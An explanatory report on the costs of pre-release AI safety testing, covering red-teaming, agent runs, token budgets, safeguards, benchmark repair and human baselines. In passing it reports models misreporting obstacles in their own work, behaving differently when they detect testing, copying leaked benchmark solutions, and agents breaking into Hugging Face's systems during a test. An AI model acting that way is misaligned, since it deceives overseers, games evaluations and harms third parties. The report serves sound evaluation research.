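# The economics of AI safety evaluation and red-teaming before release

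## The parts of pre-release safety testing and their costs

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, do much of this testing themselves. They also pay specialist firms to do some of it, and they give a few outside bodies, including government institutes, early access to their models. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, points out that the findings can decide whether a system that cost billions of dollars goes on sale. Testing also costs money, because people have to write the tests, run them and read the results, and because the developer may have to delay a product until they finish.

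### From training run to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The testing before release is fairly easy to follow because an outside evaluator published its dates along with its findings.

When training finishes, the developer has a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's parameters. The developer builds the product around it by adding standing instructions, software tools, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The model may also have learned to refuse certain requests during training. Evaluators want to test both layers of safeguards, the one inside the model and the one around it, with each turned on and off.

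Tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model could do by itself or for someone who meant harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the public report on the model's properties and risks, groups these tests into three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is roughly the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI compares the results with danger levels it defined beforehand. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for the other two categories, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

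Some ability tests are lists of questions. Others give the model software tools and a goal to pursue on its own, and each attempt at such a task is called an agent run. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, reports a test of this second kind in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It put the models into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in, and measured whether the models could find and exploit one anyway. UK AISI turned the cyber safeguards off for the test because a refusal would not have shown whether a model was able to do the task.

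An ability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues explain that the worst behaviour testers find is rarely the worst the model can produce, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the danger. The result also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record the system version, the environment, the methods used to draw out the ability and the criteria for success. Strictly speaking, if a developer changes any of these after the test, the resulting system is untested.

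Tests of behaviour measure what the model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers whether the model obeys restrictions and heeds warnings, whether it deceives users about its coding work, and whether a monitor reading its written reasoning would catch it misbehaving. OpenAI found that its newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

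Behavioural tests can yield little evidence for the money spent on them, because some models can recognise that they are being tested and act differently as a result. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this awareness in a Claude 4.6 model that it concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

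The third group of tests checks the safeguards, mainly through red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail to find weaknesses. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the usual techniques as misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. OpenAI changed what both GPT-6.2 models refuse after its own tests showed that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before.

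SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk, was the outside evaluator that published its dates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers variants of one checkpoint: one with the biological classifiers off, one with no biological safeguards at all, and several with the full set that customers would get. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It also tested a set of requests for help with evading screening. An early variant without the classifiers rarely refused them, so the inner layer of protection, the model's own refusals, was weak even though the outer layer, the classifiers, worked. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request in the set. SecureBio received new launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four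 days later.

The testing ran during the last weeks of development, while the developer was still changing the model. Such testing can produce three kinds of document. The evaluator reports privately to the developer while there is still time to fix things. The developer publishes a system card, which may include outside findings (the GPT-6 Astra card has sections on evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research). The evaluator may also publish its own account, as SecureBio did on 2 December, fifteen days after the release.

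### First, second and third parties

Evaluators are usually named for their relation to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluations on a spectrum of independence, from first-party evaluation by the developer, to second-party evaluation by a contractor, to third-party evaluation by an independent body.

OpenAI's own tests for the GPT-6.2 system card are first-party work. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, is a second party that runs private evaluations for AI developers. UK AISI is a third party because it belongs to a government department and no developer employs it.

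One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. Gray Swan (2026) also publishes a Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. It pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. The company is therefore a second party when it works under contract to a developer and close to a third party in its public work, though developers are still its customers. Papers also define "third-party" differently. *FLARE-AI* reserves the term for independent evaluators, while *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That looser definition includes a paid contractor and, read literally, another department of the same company.

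In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that the public should know how much time and how deep an access an outside evaluator had, whether the developer paid, and whether the evaluator was free to disclose its findings. SecureBio calls its assessment independent, but where it belongs on the spectrum depends more on these facts than on the label.

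Bommasani and colleagues credit third parties with three strengths: scale, since thousands of people are willing to look for flaws; diversity of background; and independence from commercial ties. The first two are hard to get before release because only those the developer lets in can test the model, in practice a handful of organisations. Even a government institute needs the developer's cooperation where no law compels access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

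Some outside evaluators are getting deeper access to developers' models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. By November it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see checkpoints, source code and training data, among other things, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science remain despite these arrangements, as Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

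### The five parts of the bill

Evaluators first have to build the tests. A test suite consists of tasks and the software, scoring rules and human comparison data needed to use them. UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This is a fixed cost, because building the network would have taken five months whether it was used to test one model or twenty. The cost recurs, however, because a test stops being informative once every leading model passes it, and the evaluator then has to build a harder one.

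To run the tests, evaluators pay for computing time or pay the developer's fee for using its model. They pay again for every model, variant and repeat, and they need repeats because a model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. A single run can cost little compared with building the test (the median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168), but evaluators choose how many runs to do, and a thorough evaluation needs many.

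Expert labour is the time people spend setting up the tests, attacking the safeguards by hand, reading what the model did and deciding what a score means. Most of this work has to be repeated for each model. For example, SecureBio's staff could not simply reuse what they had written about GPT-6 Astra, because its successor responded differently to the same requests when the classifiers were off.

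Secure access is easy to overlook. An outside evaluator needs to work with an unreleased model, sometimes one without safeguards, and the developer needs assurance that neither the model nor its trade secrets will leak. The evaluator also needs to keep its exact test questions secret, because a developer that knows them could train the model for them. Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal arrangement in which the evaluator cannot read the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests are running. They consider secure methods feasible, but much of the engineering remains to be done. Building the protected environment and agreeing on the rules are fixed costs, while the costs of opening accounts, preparing special variants and supervising the work recur with each model.

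The last part is delay. If testing postpones a model's release, the developer loses sales and may fall behind a competitor, and users wait longer for any benefits. Delay recurs with each model, but only the time added by testing counts. SecureBio had access for 22 days before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI was still preparing launch candidates for part of that time, so the testing may have added much less than 22 days, or none. The cost is easier to see when work stops. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back certain larger runs until 28 August. OpenAI was responding to an incident rather than waiting for test results, but the pause delayed planned work in the same way.

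These parts combine into a simple identity:

cost per model = (share of fixed costs) + (runs) + (labour) + (delay)

A model's share of fixed costs is what the evaluator spent on building tests and secure facilities, divided by the number of models it tests with them. The cost of runs is the number of attempts on the model and its variants, multiplied by the average price of an attempt. Labour is the staff time spent on the model, including the recurring work of secure access. Delay is the value lost because the release came later than it otherwise would have.

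The identity includes all costs regardless of who bears them, and one party rarely bears them all. A government institute may pay for building the evaluation, running it and its own staff, while the developer alone bears the lost sales, so a developer may prefer to avoid an evaluation even when it isn't charged for it. Reducing one term can also increase another. A larger team can shorten the delay but adds labour costs, and software that replaces some of the manual work lowers labour costs but raises fixed costs, which saves money only if those fixed costs are shared across enough models. Only the first term falls as more models are tested, because the others recur with each release.

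### Why an evaluation is not an audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between "evaluation" and "audit", which news reports sometimes use interchangeably. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and verification as checking whether a particular claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An audit may well include evaluations, but the audit they propose covers the company, whereas a pre-deployment evaluation covers one model in a few variants.

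Their argument for the wider view is that a correct finding about a model can still mislead people about its developer. The company may be using a riskier model internally that nobody asked about. It may change a filter or add a tool after the test, so the results no longer describe the product. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may comply with them during a longer series of automated steps. A company may also protect its public service well but its stored model parameters badly, so a thief could get the model without any of the safeguards the evaluators tested. An auditor would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and how it is used, its information security, and its governance, including who decides on a release and what happens when an employee raises a concern.

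The Hugging Face case shows why internal use belongs on that list. OpenAI's remedies included isolation, network controls and wider monitoring of its training infrastructure. A test of how a finished model answers dangerous requests would not have covered these features of the company's own systems.

Audits take longer, and their cost rises with the confidence they are meant to provide. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels. The lowest is an examination of a particular system, usually over a few weeks, with some non-public information about the company's decisions. It overlaps considerably with a thorough third-party evaluation, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. The second level takes at least months and adds staff interviews, internal records and some continuous monitoring. The third takes several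 years, and the fourth is continuous checking intended to detect deliberate deception. In January 2026 they judged that neither was feasible yet. Bengio and colleagues, writing in July, still found audits of whole organisations uncommon. Much of an audit's cost (the interviews, the security review, the examination of records) applies to the company as a whole rather than to any one model, so the identity above does not include it.

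## What it costs to run the tests on one model

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so an evaluator who knows roughly how many tokens a test will use can estimate its cost beforehand. A developer that tests its own model gives up computing capacity that it could have sold or used for training, rather than paying the list price.

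### The formula

The evaluator starts with the number of tasks in the test suite and multiplies it by the number of repeats of each task. It then multiplies by the number of configurations, meaning the combinations of model version, safeguards, scaffold and reasoning setting that it wants to compare. This gives the number of agent runs. Each run uses some number of tokens, and each token has a price:

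cost of runs = (tasks × repeats × configurations × tokens per attempt × token price) + computing time + grading

Computing costs cover the machines the agent works on, such as the servers of a simulated network, and grading costs cover the person or software that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

The figures in this example are assumed. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 100 tasks five times in each of two configurations, for a total of 1,000 runs. If each run uses 2 million tokens at an average price of $3 per million, it costs $6 in tokens, or $6,000 for all the runs. If each run also takes two hours of machine time at $1.50 an hour and costs $1 to grade, computing time adds $3,000 and grading adds $1,000, bringing the total to $10,000.

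Tokens per attempt is the hardest of these quantities to predict. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model normally processes everything that has happened so far. If each step adds an assumed 2,000 tokens to that record, a 50-step run processes about 2.6 million tokens and a 100-step run about 10 million, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the tokens. Providers often charge less for text the model has recently processed, and some scaffolds replace old steps with a summary, so the bill usually grows more slowly than this, though long tasks still cost far more than short ones.

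### What public test runs have cost

The best public accounts of run costs come from academic comparisons of agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, which are published test suites for comparing models, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They made 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, dated from 2025, and the token prices were those of 24 September 2025. None of the benchmarks tested for dangerous abilities, so the figures indicate what agent runs cost in general rather than what a safety evaluation costs.

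Costs vary widely around the average. One of the nine benchmarks, GAIA, consists of questions that an assistant has to answer by searching the web and reasoning about what it finds. Kapoor and colleagues used 165 of them. Running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the set cost $7.80, or about five cents a question. Running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cost $1,686, or about ten dollars a question.

This 216-fold difference comes from both the model and the scaffold. With the same general-purpose scaffold that Gemini used, Claude Opus 4 cost $273, which is 35 times as much. Moving Claude to a scaffold built for web research raised the cost another sixfold. The scaffold affects cost because it determines how many steps the model takes, how much text it reads at each step and how often it checks its work. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that collects published evaluation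 costs, cites another comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

Testing a model with a cheap scaffold can also understate its ability. Claude Opus 4 answered 30% of the GAIA questions with the general-purpose scaffold and 58% with the research scaffold. GPT-5 solved 12% of a set of 50 software repairs with the general-purpose scaffold, at a cost of $58, and 46% with a specialised one, at a cost of $163.

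Paying more doesn't reliably produce a higher score. In a web-browsing test, GPT-5 completed 42% of the tasks for $171 with one scaffold and 32% for $736 with another. Evaluators can't tell from the price which scaffold is best, so they have to try several.

Token prices also change. The paper reports that one GAIA run with the model DeepSeek R1 cost $73.19. In January 2026, Princeton University's leaderboard, *GAIA Benchmark*, listed a run with the same score at $5.47. The most likely explanation is that the leaderboard had begun to use a lower token price for the same run. A dollar figure for an evaluation therefore needs a date as well as a model's name.

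Computing time and grading matter more when the task is a whole research project. *PaperBench* (2025), from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts one full evaluation at about $9,500. OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, used about $400 of tokens per paper, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Each attempt also used a graphics processor for 12 hours, which adds $360 in total at the article's rate of $1.50 an hour.

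The remaining $1,320 or so is for grading. No simple check can establish whether an agent has reproduced a paper, so OpenAI broke the 20 papers down into 8,316 separate requirements and had another model, o3-mini, judge each one. *PaperBench* puts the cost at about $66 per submission, much less than an expert would charge. With o1 as the judge, grading would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, twice what the tokens for the attempts cost. Grading a hacking exercise costs almost nothing by comparison, because the agent has to find a secret string and a program can check whether it did.

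Evaluation could be expensive even before agents were tested. HELM, a 2022 Stanford University project, put 30 language models through 42 sets of mostly question-and-answer tests. The article estimates the total cost at roughly $100,000, more than twice what Kapoor and colleagues spent on agents three years later. Charges for a single commercial model ranged from $85 to $10,926. A single task in an agent test can cost hundreds of dollars, whereas a HELM question needed only one short answer. HELM's bill came from the large number of questions, most of which evaluators could later drop without changing the rankings much.

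### What repeats reveal

Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run per task for most of their evaluations. They also skipped the web-browsing test for Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected that test to cost about $20,000. Running every evaluation eight times would have raised their bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Evaluating one agent on PaperBench eight times would cost about $76,000.

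Running each task once gives an average score but can't show how dependable the model is. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's score can fall from 60% on one run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight runs of a task. If the agent had an independent 60% chance of success on every run, it would pass all eight on only 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). The 25% score means that the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally, which a single run per task could not have shown.

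How reliably a model must succeed depends on what is being tested. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds needs it to succeed every time, while an attacker may need only one success. If a model has an assumed 10% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. A test with only one run would most likely show the model failing to break in.

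Rare behaviour is even more expensive to find. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work in 1% of runs. Eight runs would have just under an 8% chance of catching it, and the evaluator would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a single scenario, 300 runs would cost about $550 at $1.84 a run, or about $50,000 at $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's Zero Energy network.

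Repeats also help evaluators catch faults in the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues describe agents that reached a provider's request limit and gave up without reporting it, so the software recorded a wrong answer. A second run at a quieter time may give a different result and expose the problem. A fault that affects every run is harder to spot. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on one scaffold before they discovered from the run records that its worked examples included questions from the test.

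With a fixed budget, evaluators have to choose between running more repeats and testing more models. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the public site that grew out of the paper, has paused adding new models and now shows agents' reliability separately. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs from the project, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Only nine of the models appear on every benchmark, and many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because agent evaluations cost so much.

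### Token budgets and hidden abilities

Most evaluators stop a run when it reaches a set token budget, and a model that hasn't finished by then fails the task. The score doesn't distinguish a model that can't do the task from one that needed more tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mainly at UK AISI, measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They studied test-time computing, which is the computing a model uses while it works on a task. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Each model made five attempts per task without being told whether its answers were right, and five more in which the software told it. The table gives the average change in score between the usual budget and the larger one.

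| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
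| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models vary widely around the two large averages, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. A small token budget can be enough. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens brought almost no improvement.

McFadyen and colleagues reused UK AISI's results from two cyberattack tests. One was a set of 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, and the other was a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million. The simulated attack has 32 steps, and each model tried it five times. All ten models tested on the hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview (the newest) after completing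 most of the steps. A model counted as "still improving" if it gained only one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Even so, for most of these models the tests gave a lower bound on what a well-funded attacker could get them to do.

At the assumed price of $3 per million tokens, an attempt at The Last Ones that uses its full token budget costs $300, and five such attempts cost $1,500. Running all 71 exercises with five attempts each would cost at most about $53,000 per model. The actual cost would be lower because a run stops when the model succeeds.

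A low budget understates the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models do better mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently, and that they don't always need fewer tokens. An evaluator that keeps the same small budget from one generation to the next may miss most of the improvement and conclude that a dangerous ability has barely grown.

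When an agent works with software tools, many short attempts are a poor substitute for a few long ones. An agent that needs 20 million tokens to break into a network will fail in all ten attempts if each is limited to 5 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that split the same total budget. On the expert questions, the ten short attempts soon did better as the budget grew. On the three benchmarks where the agent used software tools, they pulled ahead only near the largest budgets, and the newest models gained least from splitting the budget.

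Kapoor and colleagues, however, found that a higher reasoning setting left a model's accuracy unchanged or made it worse in 21 of 36 comparisons. That setting mainly changes how much a model thinks before it acts. McFadyen and colleagues kept it constant and changed how long the model could go on working, so the two findings are compatible. More tokens help when the model can use them to test an idea, see it fail and try another, as it can when attacking a network. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. This shows what the model could do for someone with little money and for a rich organisation, and whether the score was still rising when the evaluator stopped paying.

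### With and without safeguards

Safeguards increase the number of configurations to test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test a model both with and without its safeguards, since someone might defeat them or steal the model.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the point with four models, all now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from chemistry questions harmless enough for it to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70 to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, so they would have seemed about equally risky on the knowledge test alone. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than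 15%, so the refusal test alone would have put it level with o1, even though it answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly.

Running the whole suite on both versions doubles the number of runs. The bill may not quite double, because a model that refuses at the first step uses few tokens. The bill can more than double if the developer keeps changing the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, because the evaluator has to repeat tests on the new version.

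### Two opposite price trends

Running the newest models has become more expensive even though token prices have fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compares current and past prices for running benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year because of competition, better hardware and more efficient methods. Over the same period, the price of running the newest models rose by a factor of three to eighteen each year because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

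This section began by assuming a token bill of $6,000. If both trends hold for another year, matching this year's best score will cost $600 to $1,200, while running the suite on next year's best model will cost $18,000 to $108,000. These ranges are wide and come from general benchmarks, so they are a poor basis for budgeting several years ahead. Frontier developers have to pay the rising price because they are testing new models before release. Waiting a year would save most of the money, but the model would have been on sale long before then.

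In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. He argued that this makes early testing more important. An ability that costs thousands of dollars to use when it first appears may soon be affordable for almost anyone, and an expensive early test gives governments and companies some time to prepare. Cottier thought that thorough and timely evaluation would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". He gave no breakdown, so the figure is a rough guess, but it is plausible. Running the tests on twenty model versions a year, at an assumed $100,000 each, would cost $2 million, not including the cost of paying people to write the tasks.

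## What it costs to build tests and keep them useful

Few organisations publish what they spent on building a test. In an essay on testing in biology, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another biology test, at $2.9 million. Charitable grants for such work can be smaller. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people and a $200,000 grant to Apart Research, which is running a six-month project on the same subject.

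These totals don't show how much of the money is spent on writing the tasks, checking them and measuring how well people do on them. Hours of work are easier to find, and multiplying them by an assumed hourly rate gives a rough cost for each part.

### Writing the tasks and checking them

Specialists usually write the tasks, because each task has to be too hard for most models and still have an answer that someone can check. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a researcher in the right branch of mathematics needs several hours to solve a typical problem and several days to solve the hardest. Assuming 30 hours of writing and reviewing per problem at $100 an hour, the original 350 problems would have cost about $1 million.

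Test builders can avoid most of the writing by collecting existing tasks. SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, consists of real problem reports from 12 public software projects. Each comes with a programmer's fix and the automatic checks that accompanied it, so grading also costs little. But the programmers wrote those checks for one particular fix, and many correct solutions fail them.

In 2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one measure of whether its models could act autonomously, a risk category in its safety policy. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the test's tasks, with three reviews of each task. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Assuming each review took half an hour at $100 an hour, the 5,097 reviews would have cost about $255,000, or $510 for each task kept. GPT-4o's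 best score was 16% on the original test and 33% on the reviewed one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from dropping hard tasks, and the faulty tasks had made the original test substantially understate the model's ability.

Even three reviews per task missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), which make up 16% of the whole test. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of invalid tasks at 5 to 10%. In one faulty task, the checks required a function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score 84%, and the leading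 score had already reached 80.9%, so there was little real progress left to measure.

The models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from three developers about the tasks, and each model could reproduce an original fix or exact details of a task. Overly strict checks lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so no one can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low, or by how much.

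OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspect tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so at least 56 of those must have been broken. Some broken tasks had checks so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions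 from the projects' records of past changes.

The two audits took at least 2,258 individual reviews, which would cost about $226,000, assuming each took an hour. A large developer can easily afford that. A wrong decision is a more serious concern, since OpenAI uses results like these when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Specialists who write tasks from scratch make mistakes too. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When METR (2026) updated its suite of mainly software tasks in January, it revised 53 of the original 170 and removed 15. Most of those tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model cheat. A budget for a new suite should probably allow for repairing or replacing a third of the tasks.

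### Human baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Without one, an evaluator can't tell whether a model that solves 40% of a test is doing worse than a beginner or better than an expert. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to set its baselines. They work in the same software environment as the AI agents, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR records their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and it pays bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others.

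Human baselines cost more for longer tasks. If three people each spend 16 hours on a task at $100 an hour (all assumed figures), the baseline for that task costs $4,800, and baselines for 100 such tasks cost $480,000. If half of all attempts fail, the evaluator has to pay for six attempts per task to get three successes, and the total doubles to $960,000.

METR kept 286 of about 460 attempts. It excluded the rest because they failed, had problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, or were on tasks outside the suite, so the failure rate was below 38%. If METR paid for 460 attempts for every 286 it could use, the 100 baselines would cost about $772,000.

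Shorter suites are cheaper. METR's RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports 71 attempts by human experts. At the same $100 an hour, those attempts would have cost at most $57,000, or about $8,000 per task.

METR has few long tasks in its main suite and has measured human times for even fewer. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured times for only five of those 31, compared with six of 14 in the previous version. For the rest it relies on estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these come from experts' judgment or from the time someone needed while checking the task for errors. Even the measured times are probably too long, because the people METR hires know less about the background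 to a task than someone who does similar work every day.

Those times directly affect METR's results because METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For the strongest models, this figure depends heavily on the longest tasks, and therefore on estimated times. Adding long tasks makes the figure more precise. After METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, though the new range was still wide, from 170 to 729 minutes.

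Under the assumptions above, measuring the 26 missing times would cost about $125,000, or $250,000 if half the attempts failed. METR (2025) told donors that each of its main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026, so money probably isn't the only obstacle. The evaluator also has to find several people skilled enough to finish a two-day task and free to try.

### Test environments and unpublished flaws

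An agent needs an environment to work in, such as the simulated network that UK AISI spent five months building. The software that runs the tests also needs upkeep. METR wrote its own in 2023 and later moved to Inspect, a free, open-source system from UK AISI. To check whether the move changed its results, METR ran five models on both systems, and two of them scored significantly higher on the old one. An evaluator that changes its software therefore has to pay for extra runs, or it may mistake the effect of the new software for a difference between models. Some of the work on Inspect depends on small donations. One contributor asked donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, for another $10,000 to cover a month's work.

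Cybersecurity tests may need more expensive materials. If a test uses publicly known software flaws, those flaws may have been in a model's training data. Evaluators can avoid this with zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, but someone has to find or buy them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

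If a test used 20 such unpublished software flaws, the flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million. The test might not last long, because a flaw stops being useful for it once someone publishes the flaw. The evaluator would also have to decide how long it could responsibly keep a serious flaw secret from the software's maker.

One frontier developer dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the cost of buying flaws but make a poor test. Two models might search different software, so their results wouldn't be comparable, and if a model found nothing, testers wouldn't know whether there was a flaw to find. The search could also endanger other people's systems, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

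### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written tests of biological knowledge don't show whether a model can help an untrained person do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomized controlled trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

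The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure, so there was no sign that the models helped people complete the whole sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range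 from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

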